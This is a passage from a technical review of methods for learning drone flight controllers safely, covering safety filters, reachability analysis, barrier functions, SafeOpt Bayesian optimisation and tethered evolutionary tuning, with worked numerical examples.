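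Off-policy methods can learn from commands that another controller gave. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, repeated the vertical experiment in simulation with such a method, which took about 15 minutes to learn to follow the target decently. That is much longer than 60 seconds, but the method trained neural networks instead of a handful of gains, so we can infer little from the two times about which kind of method interventions hinder more.

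Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of interventions more directly. Their safety filter uses a model to plan 20 steps ahead and changes each command only as much as needed to ensure that a safe plan always remains. They trained neural networks in simulation to fly a figure of eight. When they trained with the filter, they started each trial in a state from which it could find a safe plan, and they reduced the network's reward in proportion to the size of each correction.

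The filtered networks broke a limit in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for networks trained without a filter or penalty. Filtering the commands and starting from safe states also cut the number of steps needed to reach a good score by a factor of 2.5. The full version took five times as long to compute each step, so training in simulation took roughly twice as long overall. On a real drone that receives 50 commands a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds. The filter's computation would fit into that time, so filtering would save flight time.

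This seems to contradict *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024), which describes filtering during training as safer but usually slower than adding the filter afterwards. The two are consistent if the extra time is mostly computing time.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew networks on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, five times each and always with the filter on. The best filter-trained network scored 316 out of 375. A network trained without the filter, but with a fixed penalty for each broken limit, scored 312, and one trained with neither scored 264. The gap between 316 and 312 is about as large as the variation from flight to flight, so most of the gain came from training the network to stay within the limits.

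Training with a filter can also make a controller depend on it, as it did for the pole-balancing networks that learned from a backup's corrections. In simulation, one filter-trained network scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With a penalty ten times as large, the network scored 211 either way, but it still broke limits when it flew without the filter.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a controller trained behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe controller. The filter must use the largest possible safe set, step in only when a command would take the robot outside it, and stay in place after training. The paper's tests used simulated robots, none of them drones. Engineers working with a real drone have only a cautious estimate of its safe set, so the proof describes the best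 case. It also does not cover how long training takes.

### Narrowing the allowance in flight

A measured allowance can be tighter than a guessed one. In their second experiment, Fisac and colleagues let the Pelican measure the disturbance while it flew, starting from hand-tuned gains. At each moment, the computer subtracted the acceleration that the model predicted from the acceleration it measured. A Gaussian process turned these differences into an estimate $\bar{d}(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every height and speed. The new allowance was the 95% range

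$$\bar{d}(x) - 1.96\,\sigma(x) \;\le\; d(x) \;\le\; \bar{d}(x) + 1.96\,\sigma(x)$$

After 10 seconds of flight the computer began calculating a new safe set, and it switched to that set about 2 seconds later. The new set was too large because the Gaussian process had few data points and was overconfident. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the allowed range, and a second check made the backup controller keep it away from the floor. A later analysis with 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size. From then on the drone had more room than at the start, and it flew close to the floor again while its measurements stayed consistent with the model.

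The team later found that the drone had stayed inside the final safe set the whole time, even before the computer had calculated that set. The method can therefore recover from an overly optimistic estimate.

### Checking the model during flight

The second check estimates the probability $\lambda(x)$ that the disturbance at the drone's current state lies inside the allowed range, given all measurements so far. The learning controller flies the drone only if $V(x)$ is positive and $\lambda(x)$ is above a threshold.

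Suppose the estimated disturbance at some state is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the 95% range runs from −0.39 to 0.39. New measurements nearby move the estimate to 0.3. The probability that the true disturbance lies inside the old range falls from 95% to about 68%. If the team set the threshold at 80%, the backup controller would now take over, even if the drone were in the middle of the safe set.

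Fisac and colleagues also derived a stronger check. To leave the safe set, the drone has to cross every contour of constant $V$ between the present value of $V$ and zero. If the allowed range is right all along one of these contours, the backup controller can keep the drone inside it, however wrong the model is elsewhere. Calculating the probability that the range is right was practical for only about 25 points, too few to cover a contour well, so the team flew with the simpler check. The simpler check guarantees only that the backup controller will probably keep the drone as safe as it is at that moment.

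The team tested it on a lighter Hummingbird quadrotor that followed a slow up-and-down path, with an allowance of 2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a floor fan that blew sideways and slightly upward, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The drone had to work harder to hold its position, which disturbed its height in a way the model did not include.

Without the confidence check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even with the backup controller active. The backup started braking at the right distance for a disturbance of 2, but the fan produced a larger one. In the worked example, a drone falling at 1 metre per second needs 6.4 cm to stop if it can brake at 7.8 metres per second squared, so the backup starts braking at that height. If the wind reduces the braking to 5.8, the drone needs 8.6 cm.

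With the check, the computer detected the mismatch near the floor, and the backup controller kept the drone out of the windy region for the rest of the flight. The drone stayed safe, but it stopped following the lower part of its path and could not learn to fly there.

A new analysis can reopen such a region. Herbert and colleagues added wind near the floor in their simulation. The safe set shrank at first, but further analysis showed that the wind pushed the drone upward, away from the ground, so the drone could approach the floor again. Updating the old safe set took 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for calculating it from scratch, although gathering data and fitting the Gaussian process took longer than either.

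### The cost of a fuller model

The STARMAC experiments left out most of what makes a multirotor hard to fly. A separate onboard controller kept the drone level and stopped it drifting sideways, so the experiments did not show that the method would prevent a flip if learning controlled roll and pitch. The guarantee covered collisions with the floor and ceiling but not with the walls. A motion-capture system measured the drone's state, and a laptop did the calculations.

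A fuller model needs a grid too large to compute. Herbert and colleagues considered a model with ten numbers for position, speed, tilt and rotation. With 50 grid points for each number, the grid has 50¹⁰, or nearly 10¹⁷, points. At their estimate of a thousandth of a second per point, the calculation would take about three million years.

Splitting the model into three parts, one for height and one for each horizontal direction, made the computation possible. The height part took under 2 seconds and each horizontal part about 1.6 hours. In a simulated flight, starting from the previous safe set and refining a coarse grid cut the average time to update the whole model to 3.3 minutes.

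The split works only while the drone stays nearly level. It fails in a tumble, when tilt reduces the upward thrust. The simulated drone also had to stay in a smaller space for the 3.3 minutes, more than three times as long as the first STARMAC drone took to learn its task.

A neural network can replace the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains one to estimate $V$ for a simulated quadrotor that has to pass through a gate and has 13 state variables. An earlier network for the same problem produced an estimate with ripples. The backup controller steers by the slope of $V$, so the false slopes in a rippled estimate can send it the wrong way.

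A network's estimate can also be too optimistic. *ConDR* (2026) addresses this by training the network to favor cautious estimates. In simulation, its filter overrode the quadrotor's controller in 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach, an earlier network.

### Filters that correct commands early

A barrier function needs no grid over all states. Instead of waiting for the edge of the safe set and then taking over completely, it limits how quickly the drone may approach the edge. For a drone at height $z$ above the floor, the usual condition on its vertical acceleration is

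$$\ddot{z} \;\ge\; -(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,\dot{z} - \gamma_1\gamma_2\, z$$

Engineers choose the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. With both set to 2, a drone that is 0.5 metres up and falling at 1 metre per second must decelerate at 4 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 2 metres per second squared or more. The filter replaces the controller's command with the nearest one that meets this condition. The reachability rule would not intervene until the same drone was 6 cm from the floor. A barrier function intervenes more gently but much earlier, so it rules out some fast manoeuvres that the drone could have survived.

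The condition also relies on a model. If wind pushes the drone down at 1 metre per second squared and the filter does not account for it, the drone slows at 1 instead of 2. In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network during the flight to predict such forces and add its prediction to the condition. They flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a circle past an obstacle in an 18 km/h wind. After flying through the wind once, it kept further from the obstacle. The filter ran 100 times a second and needed no flight data beforehand, while Neural-Fly, an earlier method for flying in wind, needs about 12 minutes of it.

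In *Neural Barriers* (2026), a drone of the same weight flew in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. One version began training its network after 4.2 seconds of data and another after 20 seconds. A separate correction used only the most recent second of data and updated ten times a second, so the filter could react before the network had learned. This correction does much the same job as the confidence check in the fan experiment.

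*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) replaces the simplified model with the full equations of a tilting quadrotor. Its filter runs 250 times a second on the drone's own computer. In three real flights inside a net, the filter steered the drone around cylinders that blocked a straight path. Neither the controller nor the filter used learning.

Two other projects have been tested only in simulation. In *Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs via Decentralized Navigation Functions* (2026), six drones cross paths while each learns the wind with Gaussian processes that are updated every half second.

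*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) removes the backup controller. When the model is too uncertain to guarantee that any command is safe, the program tries the command that would be safest under the model's most optimistic prediction, then measures the result and updates the model. A simulated quadrotor regained a provably safe command after about 2 seconds and then hovered. But it took 100,000 measurements a second, hundreds of times as many as the CSIRO stand, and failed more often at lower rates.

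| Source | What the learning adjusted | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Height controller and model | Real flight |
| Herbert and colleagues | Height controller and model | Simulation |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Path-following controller | Training in simulation, then real flight |
| Pan and colleagues | Model of the wind | Real flight |
| *Neural Barriers* | Model of the wind | Real flight |
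| *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* | Nothing | Real flight |
| Capone and colleagues | Model | Simulation |
| *Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs via Decentralized Navigation Functions* | Model of the wind | Simulation |

Two of the three barrier-function projects that flew real drones used learning, but only to improve the filter's model of the wind. None repeated the first STARMAC experiment, in which the controller itself learned from scratch in flight.

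Zahed, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control*, also use learning to set gains, but no backup controller interrupts the learning. Engineers first use a model to certify a library of gain settings that keep the drone within its limits. The learning program chooses only from this library and holds each choice for a minimum time, because switching rapidly between stable controllers can make a drone unstable. In simulation it chose high gains far from the target and lower ones near it. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) applies the same idea to hovering. The drawback of this approach is that the program can never find a good setting that the engineers left out of the library.

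## Flying only the controllers predicted to be safe

Zahed and colleagues need a model of the aircraft to certify their library of gain settings. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, instead predicts which settings are safe from the scores of earlier flights. It starts from one controller that engineers know can fly, and tests a new one only if its predicted score, minus a margin for error, is still good enough. If the predictions are right, the drone never needs a tether, monitor or backup controller to save it.

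*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) was the first paper to use the algorithm on a real robot.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next flight

After each flight, the computer scores the controller and fits a Gaussian process to all the scores so far. For any gain setting $a$, this gives a predicted score $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the bounds two standard deviations either side of the prediction:

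$$u(a) = \mu(a) + 2\,\sigma(a), \qquad l(a) = \mu(a) - 2\,\sigma(a)$$

A setting counts as safe if $l(a)$ is at least $J_{\min}$, the lowest score the engineers will accept. (This safe region contains gain settings, whereas the safe set in reachability analysis contains states of the drone.)

A safe setting is worth flying if it might be the best one, meaning that its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any setting. It is also worth flying if the result might enlarge the safe region. To check this, the computer calculates whether a score of $u(a)$ on that flight would qualify any setting now outside the region. Among the settings that pass either test, the drone flies the one with the widest gap between $u$ and $l$.

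Here is an invented example with a single gain, which can be any whole number. The lowest acceptable score is 40. Before the first flight, the Gaussian process predicts 40 for every gain with a standard deviation of 10, so every range runs from 20 to 60 and no gain counts as safe. The scores of neighbouring gains have a correlation of 0.8, those of gains two steps apart 0.64, and so on. The engineers know that gain 5 flies, and it scores 60. For a gain whose correlation with gain 5 is $\rho$, the prediction becomes

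$$\mu = 40 + 20\rho, \qquad \sigma = 10\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

For gain 6, this gives a predicted score of 56, a standard deviation of 6 and a range of 44 to 68, so it is safe. Gain 7 has a predicted score of 53, but its lower bound is 37, so the drone may not try it yet.

| Gain | Range after flying gain 5 | Range after also flying gain 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 to 68 (safe) | 44 to 68 (safe) |
| 5 | 60 (flown) | 60 (flown) |
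| 6 | 44 to 68 (safe) | 66 (flown) |
| 7 | 37 to 68 | 49 to 73 (safe) |
| 8 | 33 to 67 | 41 to 72 (safe) |
| 9 | 30 to 66 | 36 to 70 |

Gains 4 and 6 are equally uncertain. The drone flies gain 6, which scores 66 (the example ignores measurement noise), and gains 7 and 8 now count as safe too. Gain 8 has the widest range, and its upper bound of 72 is above 66, so the drone flies it next and skips gain 7. If gain 8 scores only 45, the lower bound for gain 9 falls to 32 and the search stops expanding in that direction.

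### Thirty flights on a real quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 with an overhead motion-capture system. They tuned the position-error and speed gains of the controller for one horizontal direction. Separate controllers handled the other directions and the heading, and the manufacturer's software controlled the tilt. In each 5-second test, the drone had to move one metre. The score penalised distance from the target, speed, tilt, rotation and large commands.

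The search covered 10,000 combinations of gains, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1. The correct sign is negative, but the team deliberately included positive gains, which would certainly crash the drone. The drone flew poorly with the starting gains, both −0.4, and was unstable with stronger ones.

The threshold has to be somewhat below the starting controller's score. In the invented example, a threshold of 60 would rule out every gain except 5, because the lower bound for each neighbour is below 60. The paper's formula seems to contain a slip, because it sets the threshold at 95% of the starting controller's cost. Lower costs are better, so the starting controller itself would fail.

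The search took 30 flights, or two and a half minutes of test time, and no flight scored below the threshold. The first three settings were close together near the starting point. The next ones were further apart and enlarged the safe region, and later ones clustered around the best setting. The final controller reached its target quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues show this improvement in flight plots but do not give a percentage.

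Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the prediction was most uncertain, which would have made the drone unstable. The LisEagle's in-flight search did not check whether controllers were predicted to be safe, so it relied on strings.

### Safety limits separate from the score

A second set of experiments did lead to a crash. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) gave the same drone a more advanced position controller with two settings. The time constant sets how quickly the drone moves toward its target, and the damping ratio sets how strongly it resists overshooting. The score now measured only position error.

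With a minimum score as the only safety rule, SafeOpt classed time constants as low as 0.3 seconds as safe, compared with 0.9 at the start. Such aggressive settings amplify measurement noise. The drone crashed badly, and the team stopped the experiment. In the first experiment, a shaking drone would have scored badly because the score included tilt and rotation. A score based on position error is barely affected by shaking until the drone loses control.

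SafeOpt-MC, an extension of SafeOpt, makes a separate prediction for each safety limit. It treats a controller setting as safe only if the unfavourable end of every predicted range is within the corresponding limit. The performance score no longer needs a minimum, so engineers can search for the fastest controller that stays within the limits.

The team limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second throughout the flight. The drone could hardly make the one-metre move with less than 0.4, so the margin was small. The search now stopped before the limit. Stronger damping also allowed a slightly shorter time constant.

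The drone then flew a circle with a radius of one metre at 1 metre per second, with its average position error also limited to 20 cm. At first it lagged behind its moving target and flew too small a circle. The search corrected this without breaking either limit. To go faster, the team added speed as an input to the Gaussian process, so that flights at one speed improved the predictions for the next. They repeatedly chose the highest speed for which they already knew a safe setting and reached 1.8 metres per second. The best settings at that speed were gentler than at 1 metre per second, and any higher speed would have broken the error limit.

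These limits only determine which controllers fly. A monitor can end a flight as soon as the drone rotates too fast, but SafeOpt gets its measurements after the test, so it cannot prevent a crash if a prediction is wrong.

### What the guarantee depends on

SafeOpt can predict the score of an untried setting only if similar gains give similar scores. The kernel, a formula inside the Gaussian process, sets how quickly the correlation between scores falls as settings get further apart. In the 30-flight experiment, the correlation was 0.48 for settings 0.05 apart and 0.14 for settings 0.1 apart.

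In the invented example, raising the correlation between neighbours from 0.8 to 0.95 would mean gain 8 was predicted to be safe after the first flight, with a lower bound of 47. If gain 8 actually scored 20, the drone would fly it and might crash. With a correlation of 0.6, the lower bound for gain 6 would be 36, so the search could never leave gain 5.

Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the kernel before the flights, because fitting it to the data during the search can make the bounds too narrow. They recommend cautious values, which require extra flights. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group that applied safe optimisation to a race car traced its safety violations to a badly chosen Gaussian process.

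The width of the bounds matters too. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of outcomes for one prediction, but the guarantee needs the bounds to hold for every setting and every flight at once. Replacing the 2 with the following multiplier achieves this:

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here $R$ measures the noise, $\gamma$ is the most information the flights so far could have given about the scores, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of the score function. The norm is large if the scores vary sharply from setting to setting.

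In practice, researchers use a constant multiplier such as 2 or 3. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested a multiplier of 2 on a simulated function, and 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit. The multiplier that satisfied the proof was above 10, because the function had a norm of 10, and with it no run broke the limit. In the invented example, a multiplier of 10 would lower the bound for gain 6 from 44 to −4. The proven bounds can therefore be so wide that the search never starts.

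The larger problem is that nobody knows the norm of a real drone's score function. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data, because too high a value makes the search overcautious and too low a value makes it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting search is safe under the paper's assumptions. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on an assumed norm.

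Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm with the fastest rate at which the score can change with the gains, which is easier to interpret. Suppose a flight scores 60, the noise is at most 2 points, and the score changes by at most 10 points per unit of gain. Every setting within (60 − 2 − 40) / 10 = 1.8 units must then score at least 40. But if the true rate is 20, a setting 1.8 units away could score as little as 22. Engineers have to know the rate beforehand, because the flights needed to measure it would themselves have to be safe.

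### Better controllers that the search cannot reach

Suppose in the invented example that gains 9 to 11 all score below 40 but gain 14 scores 90. SafeOpt can expand only from settings it has already flown, so it stops at gain 8 and never tries gain 14. This can happen even if the settings in between are not dangerous, because a sluggish controller that scores 35 blocks the search just as a crash would.

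Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore compare the algorithm with the safely reachable optimum, which is the best setting in the region that a search could establish as safe, step by step from its starting point, if it knew the safety limits almost exactly. They prove that, under the assumptions above, SafeOpt-MC will with high probability get as close to this optimum as the engineers require in a finite number of flights. This proof covers a version that also uses a known maximum rate of change. The safety proof also applies to the version they flew, but the proof that the algorithm explores the whole reachable region does not.

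A different starting controller can lead to a different optimum. Lowering the threshold can connect separate regions, but then the drone has to fly worse controllers. GoSafe, which Dominik Baumann and colleagues tested on a rotating pendulum in 2021, instead uses a backup controller to try settings outside the region already known to be safe.

Differential evolution can search without a connected series of safe settings. On the CSIRO stand, the first generation has random gains, and a child's gains can be far from its parent's, with bad controllers in between. But many candidates fail in flight, so the stand needs wires and a monitor.

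SafeOpt also needs a controller that already flies. Engineers can use the manufacturer's gains for a commercial drone, but they may not have a working controller for a new airframe or a heavy off-centre load. They can use the CSIRO stand to find one.

A large number of gains is another obstacle. At 100 values per gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations, but CSIRO's 18 gains would give 10³⁶, far too many for a computer to check. A variant that Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues flew on a quadrotor in 2017 uses a swarm-based search instead of a grid, but Fiedler and colleagues note that its safety guarantees are only heuristic. Stenger and colleagues find that the vast majority of experiments that use Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on real hardware adjust fewer than ten parameters.

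### Later methods, in flight and in simulation

SafeOpt assumes that a safe setting stays safe, but a worn propeller or a new load can make it unsafe. The method in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) compares each new score with the predicted score. If the two differ too much, it discards the old data, returns to the manufacturer's gains and restarts the search.

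They tuned four position gains on a real Crazyflie. Battery life limited each run to 16 to 20 test flights, seven or nine of them for the search. In one experiment, they cut the gains of the drone's inner tilt controller to 40% partway through. Ordinary SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs, whether it had stopped searching or kept going. The new method did not crash, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. The results were clearer in simulation, where with the inner gains at 65%, SafeOpt crashed in all 50 runs if it kept searching and the new method crashed in none.

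The method can still fail when a change occurs, because the computer detects it only from the score of a completed flight. The gains in use must keep the drone in the air until that flight ends.

SafeOpt also wastes flights enlarging the safe region in directions where no good controller is likely. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, instead choose the safe flight that reveals most about the settings that might be best, including those not yet known to be safe. Their method tuned a simulated quadrotor better than SafeOpt, averaged over 25 runs, and did not break the safety limits. They did not test it on a real drone.

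Safe exploration remains uncommon on real hardware. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies published up to 2025, and 16 of them used it. Only three of the 16 were on quadrotors: two by Berkenkamp and colleagues and one by Holzapfel and colleagues.

If a drone needs only a reset after a crash, avoiding every failure may not be worthwhile. Fiedler and colleagues note that accepting a few crashes allows bolder exploration, which can lead to better controllers. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents a method for this case. A person watches pairs of flights, picks the better one and reports any crash, and the computer ranks the crashed setting below every successful one. On artificial test functions, this led to 63% fewer crashes than the same search without crash reports. The team also used the method on real hardware,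 including a quadrotor learning backflips, where a good flight is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula.

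## Loosening the limits as the controller improves

Accepting some crashes is one way to explore boldly. Another is to start under tight limits and relax them once a controller can fly.

CSIRO's researchers tried loosening the limits as the controller improved because tight limits had produced some poor controllers. When they took the drone off its tether and let it fly freely inside the stand, some of their evolved controllers flew worse. Howard and Elfes suggest this happened because the short tether had kept the drone out of many states that it met in free flight, and had kept it close to the floor, where propellers produce extra thrust.

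### What a drone on a short tether never meets

Evolution can select only for what happens in the test flights. On the 22 cm tether, the target height stays at 20 cm for the whole course, so after take-off the drone never has to climb or descend. Its longest sideways move is 17 cm.

Short moves can hide faults in the gains. The target moves at 10 cm per second in each direction, so the drone follows a moving target for at most 1.2 seconds at a time on the short course, but for 5 seconds on a 50 cm move. If the drone lags behind, the integral term builds up and can carry it past the end point. Longer moves can make this overshoot larger.

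The wires may also have helped stop the drone at its targets. Four of the six targets on the short course lie 6 cm from the centre in both horizontal directions and 20 cm up, so they are √(6² + 6² + 20²) = 21.7 cm from the anchor. If Howard and Elfes measured the height and the wires from the same points on the drone, the wires had 3 mm of slack there. A drone that overshot outwards would have pulled them taut and stopped, whatever its gains, but in free flight the controller has to stop the drone without wires.

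### Extra thrust near the floor

A propeller close to the floor gives more thrust for the same power, because the floor deflects the air that the propeller pushes down. This is called ground effect. Howard and Elfes give a widely used formula for it:

$$\frac{T}{T_\infty} = \frac{1}{1 - \left(\dfrac{R}{4z}\right)^2}$$

Here $T$ is the thrust at height $z$, $T_\infty$ is the thrust at the same power far from the floor, and $R$ is the propeller's radius. For a radius of 12 cm, the extra thrust is 9.9% at a height of 10 cm, 2.3% at 20 cm and 0.6% at 40 cm.

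Ground effect helps a drone hold its height. With no change in the motor commands, this drone's thrust rises by 1.9% if it sinks from 20 to 15 cm, but by only 0.17% if it sinks from 40 to 35 cm. A height loop that evolved at 20 cm can therefore be slightly too weak higher up.

The formula describes a single propeller and understates the effect on a multirotor. In *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) flew a quadrotor with propellers 18 cm across. At a height of 10 cm, it needed about 10% less thrust from its propellers than at 2 metres, so the floor was adding about 11%, compared with the 5% the formula gives.

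The floor also levels a tilted drone. The propellers on its low side gain more thrust than those on its high side, and the difference turns the drone back towards level. Yang and colleagues model this levelling torque as

$$\tau = \frac{1}{8}\, b^2 \sin\delta \;\left|F'(h)\right|\, T$$

where $b$ is the distance between opposite propellers, $\delta$ is the tilt and $T$ is the thrust. $F'(h)$ is the rate at which the extra thrust, as a fraction of $T$, changes with height.

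The team measured the torque by fixing a quadrotor to a frame above a board 1.2 metres square. They tilted the board instead of the drone so that the drone's weight would not affect the reading. The torque grew in proportion to the tilt up to about 10 degrees and then stopped growing. It was largest at a height of 18 cm and smaller above and below that.

On that drone, 18 cm is about two propeller radii. Howard and Elfes treat ground effect as negligible above two radii, or above four in some circumstances. The two-radius threshold may be reasonable for thrust, but the levelling torque is almost at its peak at that height.

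The levelling torque also changes which gains are suitable. Yang and colleagues show that it affects the controller much as a larger moment of inertia would, making the drone resist changes in its rotation more strongly. Higher gains can compensate for this near the floor, but further up they are too high, and the drone may overcorrect and oscillate. Many of CSIRO's short-tether controllers oscillated on longer wires. The torque is a possible cause, but Howard and Elfes did not measure it.

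Researchers disagree about how much the torque matters. According to Yang and colleagues, *Characterization of the Aerodynamic Ground Effect and Its Influence in Multirotor Control* (Sánchez-Cuevas, Heredia Benot and Ollero Baturone, 2017) concluded that the torque mainly makes the drone more stable, and left it out of the model. The relevant experiments were at a single height, where tuning can compensate for the torque. Yang and colleagues flew figures of eight at a height of 18 cm and 3 metres per second. Correcting for the extra thrust and the changed air resistance left an average error of 12.7 cm, and also correcting for the torque reduced it to 7.0 cm.

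Their controller changes its response with height, whereas CSIRO's uses the same 18 gains at every height. Even gains evolved over a range of heights therefore have to be a compromise.

### Moving from a 22 cm tether to a 62 cm one

Howard and Elfes compared two ways of evolving a controller on the same drone, with ten runs of each. In one group of runs, the drone stayed on the 22 cm tether until all 20 controllers in the population had finished the course three times.

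The other group also started on the short tether, but only until the first controller succeeded. The computer then replaced the population with 20 altered copies of that controller, shifting each gain at random by up to 25% of the gain's range. Height gains can be anywhere from 0 to 30, so a height gain of 12 could become anything from 4.5 to 19.5. The researchers moved the drone to a 62 cm tether, the longest that kept it from hitting the fan, and evolution continued on a wider course until all 20 controllers succeeded.

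The longer tether gave the drone about 22 times as much space, since the volume within reach grows with the cube of the length.

| | 22 cm course | 62 cm course | Final test course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target heights | 20 cm | 20 to 40 cm | 20 to 40 cm |
| Farthest target north, south, east or west | 6 cm | 15 cm | 25 cm |
| Longest sideways move | 17 cm | 42 cm | 71 cm |
| Farthest target from the anchor | 22 cm | 45 cm | 53 cm |

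The two-stage runs finished after 32.5 generations on average, compared with 45.6 for the runs that stayed on the short tether. That is about 260 fewer candidates per run. The difference is statistically significant, although one two-stage run took 64 generations.

The faster finish probably came from copying a successful controller rather than from the longer tether. On the short tether, each member of the population has to improve through its own line of descendants, so the run lasts until the slowest line finishes. In the two-stage runs, all 20 members started as copies of a controller that already worked. Copying the first successful controller without changing the tether might have saved just as many generations, but Howard and Elfes did not test this.

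The search also adjusted its step size to the new stage. Each child inherits its parent's step-size factor $F$, multiplied by a random number, so values that produce good children spread through the population. If a parent has no better child within five generations, the computer draws a new value. Within two generations of the move, the average $F$ rose from 0.57 to 0.67. The copies resembled each other, so the differences between them were small, and larger factors made up for this. Howard and Elfes add that the larger space to explore may have favoured bigger steps.

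### How the controllers flew on a new course

The two groups finished on different courses, so their final scores cannot show which method is better. To compare the methods, Howard and Elfes flew the best controller from each run 20 times on a course that neither group had seen, always on the 62 cm tether.

All ten two-stage controllers coped, but five of the ten that had evolved only on the short tether struggled. If both methods were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The two-stage controllers scored 91,840 on average, and the others scored 69,811.

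The short-tether controllers' scores varied widely. If the five good ones scored about as well as the two-stage controllers, the other five averaged only about 48,000. But a short-tether controller also got the highest score on the new course, 102,363, compared with 100,188 for the best two-stage controller, so tight restraint did not prevent evolution from finding excellent controllers. All ten short-tether controllers had finished their own course three times, so that test did not separate the good ones from the bad.

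The test somewhat favoured the two-stage group because its controllers had already flown on the long tether and at the same heights, though the longer sideways moves were new to them. The experiment also changed the tether, the course and the starting population together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A drone on the short tether could have practised some height changes if the course had included lower targets.

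Howard and Elfes suggest adding more stages with a series of longer tethers. They describe flight on the 62 cm tether as effectively free, but the drone still trailed its power cable and stayed within about half a metre of the floor. The experiment included no flights without a tether.

### What protects the drone on the longer tether

A 62 cm tether no longer prevents a flip. The drone's safety now depends on the monitor and on the skill that the controllers gained during the short-tether stage.

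The monitor's task is harder than before. Suppose it ends a flight when the drone is tilted 15 degrees, rotating at 250 degrees per second and 40 cm up. If the stand only cut the motors, a drone 25 cm from centre to edge would touch the foam about 0.19 seconds later, tilted 62 degrees and still rotating, and might well land on its back. The short wires would have stopped its rotation at about 60 degrees.

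The monitor's height limit must also have risen, because some targets are now at 40 cm, but Howard and Elfes do not give the new limit.

Starting from a skilled controller only partly protects the drone. The random changes to the copies are large enough to make some of them unstable, and evolution keeps producing untested children. Still, these candidates start near a controller that flies, whereas the first generation on the short tether starts from random gains. Howard and Elfes do not report whether any drone flipped on the longer tether.

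### Asking a free drone for more speed

Engineers can limit how fast they command an untethered drone to fly and raise that limit as its controller improves. Ren and colleagues at the University of Zurich automated this for a 192-gram quadrotor.

The drone follows a fixed path, such as a figure of eight, and the computer changes only the timing. A number $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the schedule, so that the target at time $t$ is the point the original plan would have reached at time $t/\alpha$. If a lap takes 8 seconds at $\alpha = 1$, it takes 4 seconds at $\alpha = 0.5$. This doubles the speed and quadruples the acceleration, so a curve that needed 2 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, or a tilt of about 12 degrees, now needs 8 metres per second squared and a tilt of 39 degrees. A small change in $\alpha$ can therefore take a drone from easy flight to close to its physical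 limits.

The computer chooses $\alpha$ by minimising a cost:

$$J(\alpha) = \lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha + \lambda_{\text{safe}} \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \Psi\big(E_k(\alpha) - E_{\text{th}}\big), \qquad \Psi(z) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(1 + e^{\kappa z}\right)$$

The first term is smaller when $\alpha$ is smaller, so it favours speed. In the second term, $E_k$ is the predicted tracking error at step $k$, which combines the drone's distance from its target with its error in orientation. $E_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold the engineers set. $\Psi$ is almost zero when the error is well below this threshold and rises steeply above it. $\lambda_{\text{speed}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ set the weight of each term, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply $\Psi$ bends.

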